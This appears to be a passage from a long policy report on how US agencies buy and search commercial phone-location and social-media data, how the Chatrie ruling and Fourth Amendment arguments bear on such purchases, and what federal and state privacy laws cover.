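The two-area search lets an analyst apply the repeat-visit rule from the mosque example to people who attend more than one protest. In an invented city, two marches take place three weeks apart, with 3,000 demonstrators at each, 1,000 of whom attend both. Another 2,000 people are shopping or passing through on each march day, and 100 of them are there both times. The same 150 police officers, reporters and street vendors work at both marches. In this example, Webloc's data includes one phone in five.

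| Search | Demonstrators | Passers-by | People working | Share who are demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First march only | 600 | 400 | 30 | 58% |
| Both marches | 200 | 20 | 30 | 80% |

The second search returns 250 phones, four-fifths of which belong to committed demonstrators, and their overnight locations suggest an address for each. The search is a fairly good way to find some of a movement's regulars, but a poor way to count the movement because it misses 800 of the 1,000 people who attended both marches. The list still includes reporters, who, like the cleaner at the mosque, were there for work.

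Penlink told Citizen Lab that its suppliers get users' consent and filter out sensitive locations, in line with the FTC's orders. If the filter works, a search for phones inside a mosque should return nothing. Whether it also protects protesters depends on what the suppliers count as sensitive, since not all of the FTC's orders cover protests. Phones also still appear in the streets around a filtered location.

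Penlink also said Webloc holds no data on age, gender or interests, but the 2021 documents list all three. The company may have removed this data since then. However, a 2025 Penlink brochure advertises "demographic insights" and shows a list of the apps on a phone, which can suggest the owner's religion or sexuality.

Tangles starts with a name, email address, phone number or username, finds the person's accounts, and shows what they post, whom they know and which events they attend. It can detect faces in a photograph and try to identify them, rate the sentiment of someone's posts, and put accounts on a watch list. It searches large platforms such as Facebook, X, TikTok and Telegram, as well as the payment service Venmo, where some users leave their payments public. The sentiment rating, which may mark a post as angry or approving, is crude and could easily misclassify a sarcastic post.

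### Protests in the record

The best-documented cases of protest monitoring involve an earlier administration and a city police force. In 2020 DHS used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon, according to an internal DHS report that Senator Ron Wyden published. A leaked Cobwebs training manual from the same year used Black Lives Matter groups, protesters and a journalist as sample targets. Another manual from 2022, when a Democrat was president, explained how to target people from the 6 January 2021 protest at the Capitol.

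Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought Tangles and Webloc in 2023 for sex-trafficking investigations, using state money meant for border security. They also used the system to investigate burglaries and a cigarette theft, and to monitor protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited. Citizen Lab cites the department's own report for these uses, so the evidence for them is unusually solid. Citizen Lab does not specify whether officers monitored the protests through phone locations, social media or both. Police often have good reason to plan for a protest near a candidate, and checking public posts about its time and place is much less intrusive than listing the phones that were there.

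The contracts, official documents and reporting described here do not show ICE using Webloc to draw a boundary around a protest or a place of worship. DHS did not answer Cox's questions about how ICE uses the tool.

A newer ICE contract comes closer to monitoring opinion itself. The agency asked contractors to watch nine social media platforms in real time and log criticism every day, then hired the firm Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). YAC News is a small outlet, and the contractor's actual work may differ from what the agency requested. A press office could also use a log that counts critical posts, and the privacy risk depends on whether the log records who wrote them.

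### Local buyers and the reasons agencies give

Citizen Lab found Webloc contracts with police and prosecutors in both large and small places, from Los Angeles and the New York boroughs of Queens and the Bronx to Elk Grove, a city in California. In November 2026 a Bloomberg investigation identified further customers around the world, according to Mackay (2026), in *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System*. Some of the American purchases have public prices:

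| Buyer | Products | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Tangles and Webloc | Sept 2025 – Sept 2026 | up to $2,284,750 |
| Texas Department of Public Safety | Tangles, for 230 users | 2024–2029 | $5.3 million |
| Dallas police | Tangles, probably with Webloc | 2025–2028 | $303,963 |
| Pinal County sheriff, Arizona | Tangles and Webloc | 2022–2023 | about $90,000 |

The Texas contract costs about $4,600 per user per year, a price even a modest police department could afford for a few analysts. Use varies a lot. One analyst in Pinal County had used the software only a few times, while Los Angeles police queried the Cobwebs system 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023.

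Penlink says that its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children, combat human and drug trafficking, and identify possible terrorist threats. Some documented cases support the claim that the tools can help. In Tucson, officers looked for advertising IDs that had been near a series of burglaries and thefts. They found the bar where a suspect worked, his former girlfriend, and a flat where the phones went after each crime. In Goliad County, Texas, police had a shop receipt and were looking for a driver suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. An analyst using Webloc found six phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint. The sheriff did not say whether this led to an arrest.

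It is much harder to judge how often the data solves a case. ICE did not keep count in 2020. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none gave an example of Tangles appearing in court records. A lawyer for the ACLU concluded that the tool was either a waste of money or something the police were hiding from the courts. Officers may also treat the result as a tip and then gather other evidence, with only that evidence reaching a judge. That would explain why Tangles is missing from court records, but a defendant could then never challenge a search that had started with the wrong phone.

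Commercial location data is better suited to listing people at a protest than to finding a particular person. To find a kidnapped child or a fugitive, investigators need one particular phone, which may not be in the data. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, once tried to use Venntel's data to find where its targets lived, but failed because those people were not in it. A search for people at a march will still return any demonstrators who are in the data. The reasons agencies give in public mostly concern searches for particular people, for which incomplete data is a serious handicap.

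### The FBI director's answers

The FBI was once a Venntel client, and in 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, disclosed that it had run a pilot project using purchased phone location data, according to Project Salt Box's *To locate targets, ICE turns to the industry tracking Americans' phones*. Wray testified that, to his knowledge, the FBI was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising.

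On 18 March 2026 Senator Wyden read that statement to Wray's successor, Kash Patel, at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing. Gizmodo quotes Wyden asking whether it was still true and whether Patel would commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and does buy "commercially available information" in ways consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, as FedScoop (2026) reported. He added that it had produced "valuable intelligence".

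The Washington Times (2026) took Patel's answer as confirmation that the FBI buys location data collected through online advertisements. That is the natural reading, since Wyden had asked about nothing else and Patel did not deny it, but "commercially available information" also covers property records and news databases, which every police force uses. Patel clearly declined to give the commitment, and he did not disclose what the FBI buys, from whom, or how many Americans are in the data.

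Wyden called the practice an "outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment". The Republican senator Tom Cotton defended it as fair game, arguing that private companies can buy the same data. Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, argued that the risk of federal abuse, once theoretical, now felt more immediate. In the same month 72 members of Congress asked the DHS inspector general to investigate ICE's purchases because the agency had resumed a practice that the previous investigation had seemed to end.

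### Visa holders and the reading of posts

The State Department has judged foreigners' views from their own social media posts, which doesn't require buying data or inferring beliefs from location. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the department was starting an effort called "Catch and Revoke". Officials would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas.

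Identifying support for Hamas is harder than guessing someone's party because a model has to distinguish it from support for Palestinians and criticism of Israel's war in Gaza, and people use some of the same slogans for all three. None of the experiments described earlier tested anything similar. If few students had posted in support of Hamas, most of those a model flagged would probably be false positives, as in the earlier examples of rare traits.

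Evidence from a trial in Boston in July 2025 suggests that the government picked some of its targets by having analysts read through names. A senior HSI official testified that they had worked through about 5,000, mostly from Canary Mission, a private, anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel, and had written reports on between 100 and 200 of them. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the cases that became known. One involved a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, whom immigration officers arrested on the street after she had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper.

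The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association brought the Boston case, and in September 2025 Judge William Young ruled for them. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens, and that officials had violated those rights by singling out pro-Palestinian noncitizens for deportation over their political speech. His January 2026 remedy protected only members of the two associations, so it left out most foreign students.

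The government had more success in other courts. Also in January 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled 2–1 against Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University. The judges held that Khalil had to take his claim through the immigration courts first, which can take years, and did not decide whether the government may deport someone for such speech. An immigration judge, however, ended the deportation case against the Tufts student. Together, these rulings protect the right to speak fairly well in principle but leave many of the people who rely on it without a quick way to enforce it.

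None of the three decisions settled whether the government may use AI to read visa holders' posts. Three trade unions raised that question in a separate lawsuit in October 2025, arguing that the monitoring makes their foreign members afraid to post.

### NSPM-7 and who may be profiled

The stated aim of NSPM-7, President Trump's September 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism, is to "disband and uproot networks, entities, and organizations" that promote organised violence or intimidation. It gives agencies no new powers, as even its critics at the campaign group Free Press accept. In *Enemies of the State*, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) argue that its effect comes from directing several agencies to use their existing powers against the same people.

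The fear about profiling comes from the memorandum's list of suspect views, such as "anti-American" ones. Many people who have never considered violence hold views that an official could describe that way. An agency investigating a crime looks for phones that were near it, as Tucson's police did with the burglaries. An agency trying to find people who hold a particular belief could use Tangles to search for posts that express it, or Webloc to find phones that were at the events of groups that hold it.

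Officers have always considered ideology in terrorism investigations that begin with evidence of a plot, including those of the far right. A defender of the memorandum could cite this practice and argue that the memorandum also concerns violence. That defense is weaker for a search that begins with ideology, because so few people commit such crimes that nearly everyone the search finds will be innocent.

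Haas (2026), in *The Trump administration's global campaign against 'radical left terrorism'*, sees a major shift from policies that mainly targeted foreign threats, and calls the NSPM-7 memorandum the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. Jindia and Benavidez allege that DHS has surveilled and investigated people for protesting, handing out leaflets about their rights, and texting about where immigration officers are. Civil liberties groups from across the political spectrum have denounced the memorandum, according to Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump's NSPM-7* (2026). The Democracy Defenders Fund's *Standing Up for America's Civil Society and the Right to Peacefully Protest* (2026) also opposes it, but notes that strong legal protections remain. These protections do more for people the government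 prosecutes than for people it only watches.

### Use, capability and allegation

The claims about these agencies differ a great deal in how well the evidence supports them.

**Documented use**

- CBP and ICE searched bought phone locations for border crossings and for immigrants to arrest, and a CBP official used them to follow coworkers.
- DHS compiled dossiers on Portland protesters with Tangles in 2020.
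- Tucson police used Penlink's tools to trace a burglary suspect and to monitor protests.
- HSI analysts wrote reports on people from Canary Mission's list.
- The FBI buys commercially available information, by its director's account.

**Documented capability**

- Webloc can list the phones in an area, find those that were also somewhere else, and show where each one probably lives.
- Babel Street's software can follow phones to and from abortion clinics and places of worship, as demonstration videos obtained by 404 Media and other outlets showed.
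- Tangles can rate the sentiment of a person's posts and map their contacts.

**Allegation**

- ICE uses Webloc to identify people at protests or places of worship. The tool makes this possible, and ICE has not explained what limits it applies.
- AI chose the visa holders whom the government tried to deport for their views. Axios reported the plan, but the trial evidence points mainly to a private list.
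- NSPM-7 has led agencies to profile people by belief. Free Press describes surveillance of lawful protest, but the link to bought data is still an inference from the memorandum's wording and the tools the agencies own.

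## Chatrie v. United States and whether the government may buy what it cannot seize

ICE's lawyers defended its data purchases with the third-party doctrine, a rule that the Supreme Court made in the 1970s and narrowed in 2018 and June 2026. Neither later ruling concerned a purchase, so government lawyers can still argue that an agency may buy records it would need a warrant to demand.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge or magistrate issues a warrant after finding probable cause to expect evidence in a particular place. Police need a warrant only if their conduct counts as a search, which since *Katz v. United States* (1967) has included intruding on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

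### From bank slips to cell towers

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a robbery suspect had dialled on a landline. Applied broadly, this reasoning would leave almost everything a data broker holds unprotected, since people usually gave it to some company first.

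*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Investigators of a string of robberies used court orders that did not require probable cause to obtain records of the cell towers to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected. One carrier handed over 127 days of records, and the order to another covered seven. The Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records reveal far more than bank slips do, and that people do not really choose to share them, because a phone creates them automatically and few people can manage without one. The Court left *Miller* and *Smith* in force and did not decide whether obtaining less than a week of records is also a search.

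### Two hours of a phone's movements

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras recorded him apparently talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a boundary at a certain time. The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service logged users' positions about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

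According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google first gave police records, without names, of 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them and received two hours of each one's movements, including those outside that radius, then asked for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after it.

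On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that two hours is too short to reveal much about anyone. She reasoned that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, or let officers see who attended a single event, such as a political rally. She also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion has gone far enough.

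The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data, since Location History was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan replied that Google had prompted users repeatedly and warned owners of Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but had not told them how often it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something, so a rule based on opting in would leave very little protected.

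Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined Kagan's opinion. Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He would drop the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine and ask whether the government had searched a person's "papers" or "effects", the Fourth Amendment's terms. He counted Location History as Chatrie's effects, meaning his personal property, because Google's terms called it the user's information and let users edit, export or delete it.

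Justice Alito, dissenting, compared Google to the bank in *Miller* and argued that by letting Google use his location for its own business, Chatrie had taken the risk that Google would disclose it. Alito also thought the Court should not have taken the case, because Google began storing Location History on users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Thomas joined only that part of the dissent. Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had disclosed his public movements voluntarily.

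The justices sent the case back to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled the second and third steps invalid because officers, rather than a magistrate, chose whose movements and names to see. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina's NC Criminal Law blog, predicts that the courts will admit the evidence anyway because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

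The appeals court's answer will matter for protests. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes a test Kavanaugh suggested during argument, under which a geofence warrant would be valid if everyone inside the boundary was likely a suspect or a witness. After an assault at a march, a warrant that passed this test could give police the phone records of everyone who marched.

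### Demanding records and buying them

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government had forced a company to hand over records. As of summer 2026, no court appeared to have squarely decided whether buying similar records is a search, according to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*.

Chatrie did not involve a purchase of data, so Kagan's choice of verbs is weak evidence on whether the government may buy it, and her wording gives some support to each side. In her introduction she writes that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which describes compulsion. Elsewhere she writes that they conduct a search when they "acquire" or "access" it, and an agency that buys data does both.

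Secrecy helps to explain why the question has gone unanswered for so long. In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) describes an Arizona case in which ICE noticed in Venntel's data that phones were crossing the Mexican border near a closed KFC restaurant, probably through a tunnel. ICE tipped off the local police, who stopped the restaurant owner's car, found drugs, and attributed the stop to an "equipment violation". Defendants cannot challenge tracking they do not know about. Babel Street's contracts forbid agencies to mention its location data in legal proceedings.

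Purchased location data resembles the kinds that the Supreme Court has now protected:

| | Tower records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* | Brokers' data from phone apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | An area of 1/8 to 4 square miles | About 20 metres | Varies, often based on GPS |
| Points per day | 101 on average | About 720 | 263 on average in one Missouri investigation |
| How the government got it | Court order | Warrant | Purchase |
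| Was it a search? | Yes | Yes | No ruling |

### The case for letting agencies buy

Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, has made the best-known argument that agencies may buy the data, at least under current conditions. As Tokson describes it, the argument relies partly on *Maryland v. Macon* (1985) to show that an officer may buy what anyone else may buy. In that case, police bought magazines in a shop open to the public, and the Court held that they had not searched the shop by entering it or seized the magazines by paying for them.

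In the other part, Kerr compares data to a shared house. One occupant can let the police in without asking another who is out, even though both expect privacy there. Kerr argues that a company and its customer share control of the customer's data in the same way, so the company can agree to hand it over, with or without payment.

Kerr (2026) was on the losing side in *Chatrie*, having argued in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* that obtaining the Location History was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers. But the shared-house argument still stands, because it does not depend on the third-party doctrine. Under that argument, the customer has a right to privacy, but somebody else may waive it. Kagan did not address this point.

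The argument depends on how closely an app company resembles a housemate. Tokson objects that housemates both live in the house, while an app company has no private life in its customers' location data. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Resch quotes, likens the purchases to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key. Courts have long held that a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home. An app company falls somewhere between a housemate and a landlord, since it uses the data itself, for advertising or to improve its service. A broker that bought the data from another broker seems much closer to a landlord, and perhaps even less like a housemate than a landlord is, because the phone's owner has never dealt with it.

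ICE makes a different argument, that the Fourth Amendment is not a concern because purchased location data comes with an advertising ID rather than a phone number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this spurious, and *Chatrie* makes it hard to maintain. Google attached no names to the records it supplied in the first two steps, yet the justices told the appeals court to check whether the warrant was valid at every step. That would be pointless if the first two steps were not searches, and Gorsuch wrote explicitly that they were.

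### The case for requiring a warrant

Tokson argues that location data is not really for sale to the public, because Venntel and Babel Street sell their tracking services only to governments, a Venntel licence costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and marketers get large anonymous blocks of data. This is the weakest part of the article. Tokson treats the Denver group that tracked priests as an exception, but the anti-abortion campaign's advertising agency also got data on clinic visitors from a broker's website.

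Tokson's second argument applies even if the data is easy to buy. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. Anyone could have bought or rented such a camera, but the Court held that using it was a search because it was not in general public use. Phone location data is also for sale, but few people buy it. However, this test protects people less as the market grows. If it became cheap and common for people to track their neighbours, the police could do it too.

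His third argument is that the government cannot pay someone to get around the Constitution. If Venntel started selling heat scans of people's homes, an agency that bought one would be doing what *Kyllo* forbids. Tokson adds that many agencies began buying location data soon after *Carpenter*. A Homeland Security purchase order with Venntel is dated 7 August 2018, less than seven weeks after the ruling. The timing suggests an effort to avoid *Carpenter*, but the Internal Revenue Service had started using Venntel in 2017, so that cannot have been every agency's reason. If the argument is right, though, an agency would need a warrant whatever its motive.

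Dori Rahbar similarly argued in the Columbia Law Review in 2022 that buying location data violates *Carpenter* and evades the Fourth Amendment. Aaron Sobel's *End-Running Warrants* discusses a complication called the state action problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, and a broker that gathers data for advertisers is neither. Tokson thinks a court might treat Venntel as part of the government because it works closely with agencies and sells mainly or only to them. A simpler answer is that the search happens when the agency obtains the data, whoever collected it. *Chatrie* supports that answer, since Google had also collected Location History for its own reasons.

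Much of Kagan's reasoning carries over to purchases. She wrote that people do not give companies private information to pass freely to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Laperruque and Ringrose think it makes little sense for the answer to change because the government paid. Consent is also weaker in the broker market. Google at least told users it would record their location, whereas one of Gravy's suppliers never mentioned brokers or governments.

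One of Kagan's reasons does not apply to purchased data. She called Location History a kind of personal journal that people consult to remember a restaurant or a holiday, which makes it more their own than a phone company's tower records. People do not use a broker's database that way. Gorsuch's reasoning applies even less well, because a phone's owner usually cannot see, edit or delete what Venntel holds. He might still vote against purchases, but he would need another ground. On balance, critics of the purchases now have the better argument about phone location data, but a judge could still rule for the government without contradicting *Chatrie*.

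### Whether an inference can be someone's property

A 2026 proposal would extend the Fourth Amendment to inferences by treating what an AI system concludes about a person as one of that person's "effects". This is attractive because it would cover inferences drawn entirely from unprotected data. If an agency's model inferred someone's religion from shopping records, the agency could need a warrant for the inference even though it needed none for the records.

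Gorsuch relied on the control that Google gave Chatrie over his own records, but a broker makes its party score itself and usually keeps it hidden, so the person it describes has a weaker claim to own it. That claim would be stronger in states whose laws let people demand or delete their files. Alito objected that, even for Location History, nobody owns the historical facts about his own movements. In his example, police could ask the proofreader of a suspect's unpublished memoir whether the suspect was at the robbery. If people do not own facts about themselves, they would have trouble claiming to own a broker's guesses about those facts.

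Treating inferences as a person's "effects" is especially odd when the inferences are wrong. The broker's file that described a married, childless woman as a Southeast Asian single mother of two would have to count as her property, although it does not describe her. And when an agency draws the inference itself, the "effect" does not exist until the supposed search is over. A detective who concludes from a bumper sticker that a driver is a Republican has also made an inference, and no court would require a warrant for it. A workable rule would have to separate ordinary police reasoning from software that sorts a million people, perhaps on the basis of scale, but the word "effects" provides no basis for drawing that line.

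### Congress and the Section 702 fight

Congress could settle the question of purchases without waiting for the courts. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' location and communications records from brokers without a court order. Twenty senators introduced it, according to *End-Running Warrants*. The House passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended. Laperruque and Ringrose still recommended the Act in July 2026 because litigation is slow. The warrant in *Chatrie* was seven years old by then, and the appeals court has yet to decide whether it was valid.

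A bipartisan group later put a warrant requirement for purchases into the Government Surveillance Reform Act and tried to attach its reforms to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies order American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. It does not cover purchases, but Congress has to renew it periodically, which gives reformers leverage.

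Americans' messages to those foreigners end up in the same databases, and the FBI searches them without a warrant. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters of renewal can cite that drop and the government's statement that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

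The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress kept it in force with short extensions. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that the uproar over this choice could prevent a final extension, and Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) describes a collapse in Democratic support. The law lapsed on 12 June.

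Collection continued after the lapse in June because a special court had approved the programme for another year in March, and the law allows it until that approval expires. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this will happen on 17 March 2027. Agencies therefore lost little from the lapse, and Congress still has time to act.

The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress begins in January. Senator Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta expects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme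 instead.

On 12 November EFF and more than 25 other groups urged Congress not to use the defence bill this way. They asked for a court order before agencies search Americans' messages, and for an end to purchases from data brokers. Congress could grant either demand without the other. On 4 December *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described the law as lapsed. Its latest information on the defence bill was from 18 November, when House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal. If they include it without conditions, reformers will not have as good a chance to limit purchases until the law next comes up for renewal.

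### Buyers and data beyond a warrant rule

A warrant rule would not have stopped The Pillar, the Denver group or CatholicVote. The Fourth Amendment binds the government, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that *Chatrie* restricts law enforcement rather than the companies holding the data. The bills would not restrict private purchases either. A private group could compile a list and give it to an agency, as long as the group had not acted as the agency's instrument. Homeland Security analysts worked through names from the Canary Mission website without having to buy anything.

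Foreign governments do not need American warrants either, so the rule would not affect a campaign like the one Israel's foreign ministry hired a firm to plan for churches. It also would not help most foreigners whose data American agencies buy. The court order that EFF and its allies want for Section 702 searches would cover only Americans' communications, and the limits reformers seek on purchases would also mainly protect Americans.

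The rule would also do little to protect most of the data that brokers sell. *Chatrie* protects phone location records, and *Miller* still governs bank records. Alito's dissent lists Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments as data that the third-party doctrine still covers, while warning that the majority's logic may extend beyond location. Laperruque and Ringrose read the opinion as setting a two-part test, based on how sensitive the data is and whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to see and use it. Web browsing might be protected under that test, but a Reddit comment would not be, because its author posted it for others to read. Police and intelligence agencies could therefore still collect someone's comments about cars and films without a warrant, and use a language model to infer which party the writer supports.

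## US privacy laws and whether they reach inferences

Warrant rules limit what the government may obtain, but whether a company may sell the data at all depends on privacy statutes. As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal privacy statute. The latest attempt, the SECURE Data Act, went to a House committee on 21 April 2026 (LegiScan, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP called the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive law by the end of the year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). Two earlier bills, from 2022 and 2024, failed partly because lawmakers from California and elsewhere did not want a federal law to override their own states' rules.

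The US has narrow federal privacy laws as well as state ones. Byte Back (2026) counted 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws in June, up from 20 in January.

### What the federal rules cover

The older federal statutes each cover one trade or group, such as hospitals and health insurers, banks, or websites that collect data from children under 13. A hospital's records are therefore protected, but a broker's guess from shopping data that someone is ill usually is not. Three more recent measures concern brokers directly:

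| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act | Stops brokers from passing sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to organisations they control | In force since June 2024 |
| Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data | Bans or restricts deals that would give six countries large sets of records, such as the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices | In force since April 2025 |
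| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposal | Would have applied credit-reporting rules to brokers that sell data such as income and credit history | Proposed December 2024, withdrawn May 2025 |

None of these stops an American company from selling another American company a guess about someone's politics. The first two apply only to a few foreign buyers. Israel, whose foreign ministry hired a firm to plan advertisements for churchgoers, is not among them. The withdrawn proposal was mainly about financial data, so it would probably not have covered a party label sold for advertising. The FTC's orders against location brokers bind only the companies named in them.

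The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 lists religion as sensitive data, but not political opinion. It also covers any other data that a broker sells for the purpose of identifying something on the list. A broker that sold supermarket records to a Chinese state company so the company could identify Muslims would break the law, even if the records contained no information about religion.

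### California's right to see a guess

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020, gives residents the right to see the data a company holds about them, correct or delete it, and forbid its sale. The law's definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour or attitudes.

In *Opinion No. 20-303*, written for the California attorney general's office, Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded that under the California Consumer Privacy Act, companies must disclose their own inferences about a consumer who requests them, if the inferences come from the kinds of data listed in the act and the company uses them to profile the person. They gave "likely voter" as an example of such an inference. A shop that works out a customer's full ZIP code to deliver a parcel, then deletes it, has nothing to disclose because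 it has not created a profile.

The company must disclose an inference whether it collected the underlying data, bought it or found it in public records. The act does not cover public records, so a broker can leave a property record out of its reply to a request, but it must disclose a label such as "likely Democrat" based partly on that record.

Businesses had objected that disclosing inferences would reveal trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that a company has to disclose only the inferences its algorithm produced about the person, and can keep the algorithm secret. A company that claims a particular inference is a trade secret has to prove it. Their opinion does not bind judges, although California courts usually give such opinions weight.

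The CCPA's right to delete is weaker than its right to see inferences. It covers only data that a company collected from the person, so it doesn't reach data held by brokers, which by definition have no direct relationship with that person. The Delete Act of 2023 closed most of this gap for brokers. California residents can now send one request to every registered broker through a state website, and since August 2026 brokers have had to carry out these requests and check for new ones every 45 days. They must delete both the inferences and the data behind them, apart from exempt records. But the Delete Act covers only brokers, so a supermarket that infers a customer's religion from purchases only has to show the customer the inference, not delete it.

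Deleting a broker's record does not remove copies the broker has already sold. The CCPA also exempts non-profits and government agencies, so the Denver non-profit that tracked priests would not have had to respond if a Californian priest had asked to see his file.

### How many brokers comply

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested compliance by reading the privacy policies of all 522 brokers on California's 2025 register, once in June 2025 and again 45 days after a 1 July deadline. By that deadline, each broker had to publish how many requests it had received to delete data, stop selling it, limit its use, and disclose what the broker collects and sells. Only 9% had published everything required, and 45% had published none of it.

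The 9% figure measures compliance with reporting rules, so a broker could honour every request and still fail because it left out one number. Brokers that published figures reported fulfilling more than 80% of most kinds of request, but those reports are hard to trust. Of 457 brokers compared, only 27 had published figures that matched those in the state's 2026 register, though the two should have been the same.

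The second test says more about what an ordinary person would experience. The researchers went through the request forms of 250 brokers, chosen to include some that reported no requests and some from each quarter of the rest by number of requests. They then weighted the results to represent all 522:

- 43% did not let people exercise all six of their rights.
- 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it.
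- 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder, such as making people fill in the same form several times.

One broker made people solve eight puzzles in a row to show they were human. Some checks have a good reason, since without them a stranger could request someone else's file. But nobody gains much by stopping the sale of a stranger's data, and the law forbids identity checks for that request, among others.

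The right that matters most for inferences is the right to see them. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, a study at the University of California, Irvine, tested this right by requesting personal data from all 543 brokers then registered. More than 40% never replied.

Few people use some of these rights. Among brokers that reported how many requests they received in a year to limit the use of sensitive data, the median was zero. The new deletion website should help because one request reaches every registered broker, but requests made there do not reach unregistered brokers.

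Brokers face no fine for ignoring the rules on publishing figures, but those that fail to register or to delete data on time face fines of $200 a day. Californians can generally sue a broker only after a data breach. The state's legislators dropped a broader right to sue in 2018, in a compromise that kept a stricter version of the law off the ballot. Gueorguieva and colleagues want to restore that right, which seems sensible because a single regulator has to supervise more than 500 brokers.

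### Maryland's ban and the complaint against Penlink

California lets brokers sell sensitive data unless the person objects. A Maryland law passed in 2024 bans such sales. The law's definition of sensitive data includes religious beliefs, sexual orientation and precise location, meaning any location accurate to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres).

Maryland amendments that took effect on 1 July 2026 extended the location rule to vehicles. They also bar brokers from selling personal data to agencies that enforce immigration law unless the law requires the sale or the agency has a warrant, according to *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026). Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Joffe-Block that brokers cannot hand over a Marylander's sensitive data in response to an ICE subpoena, which ICE can issue without a judge's approval.

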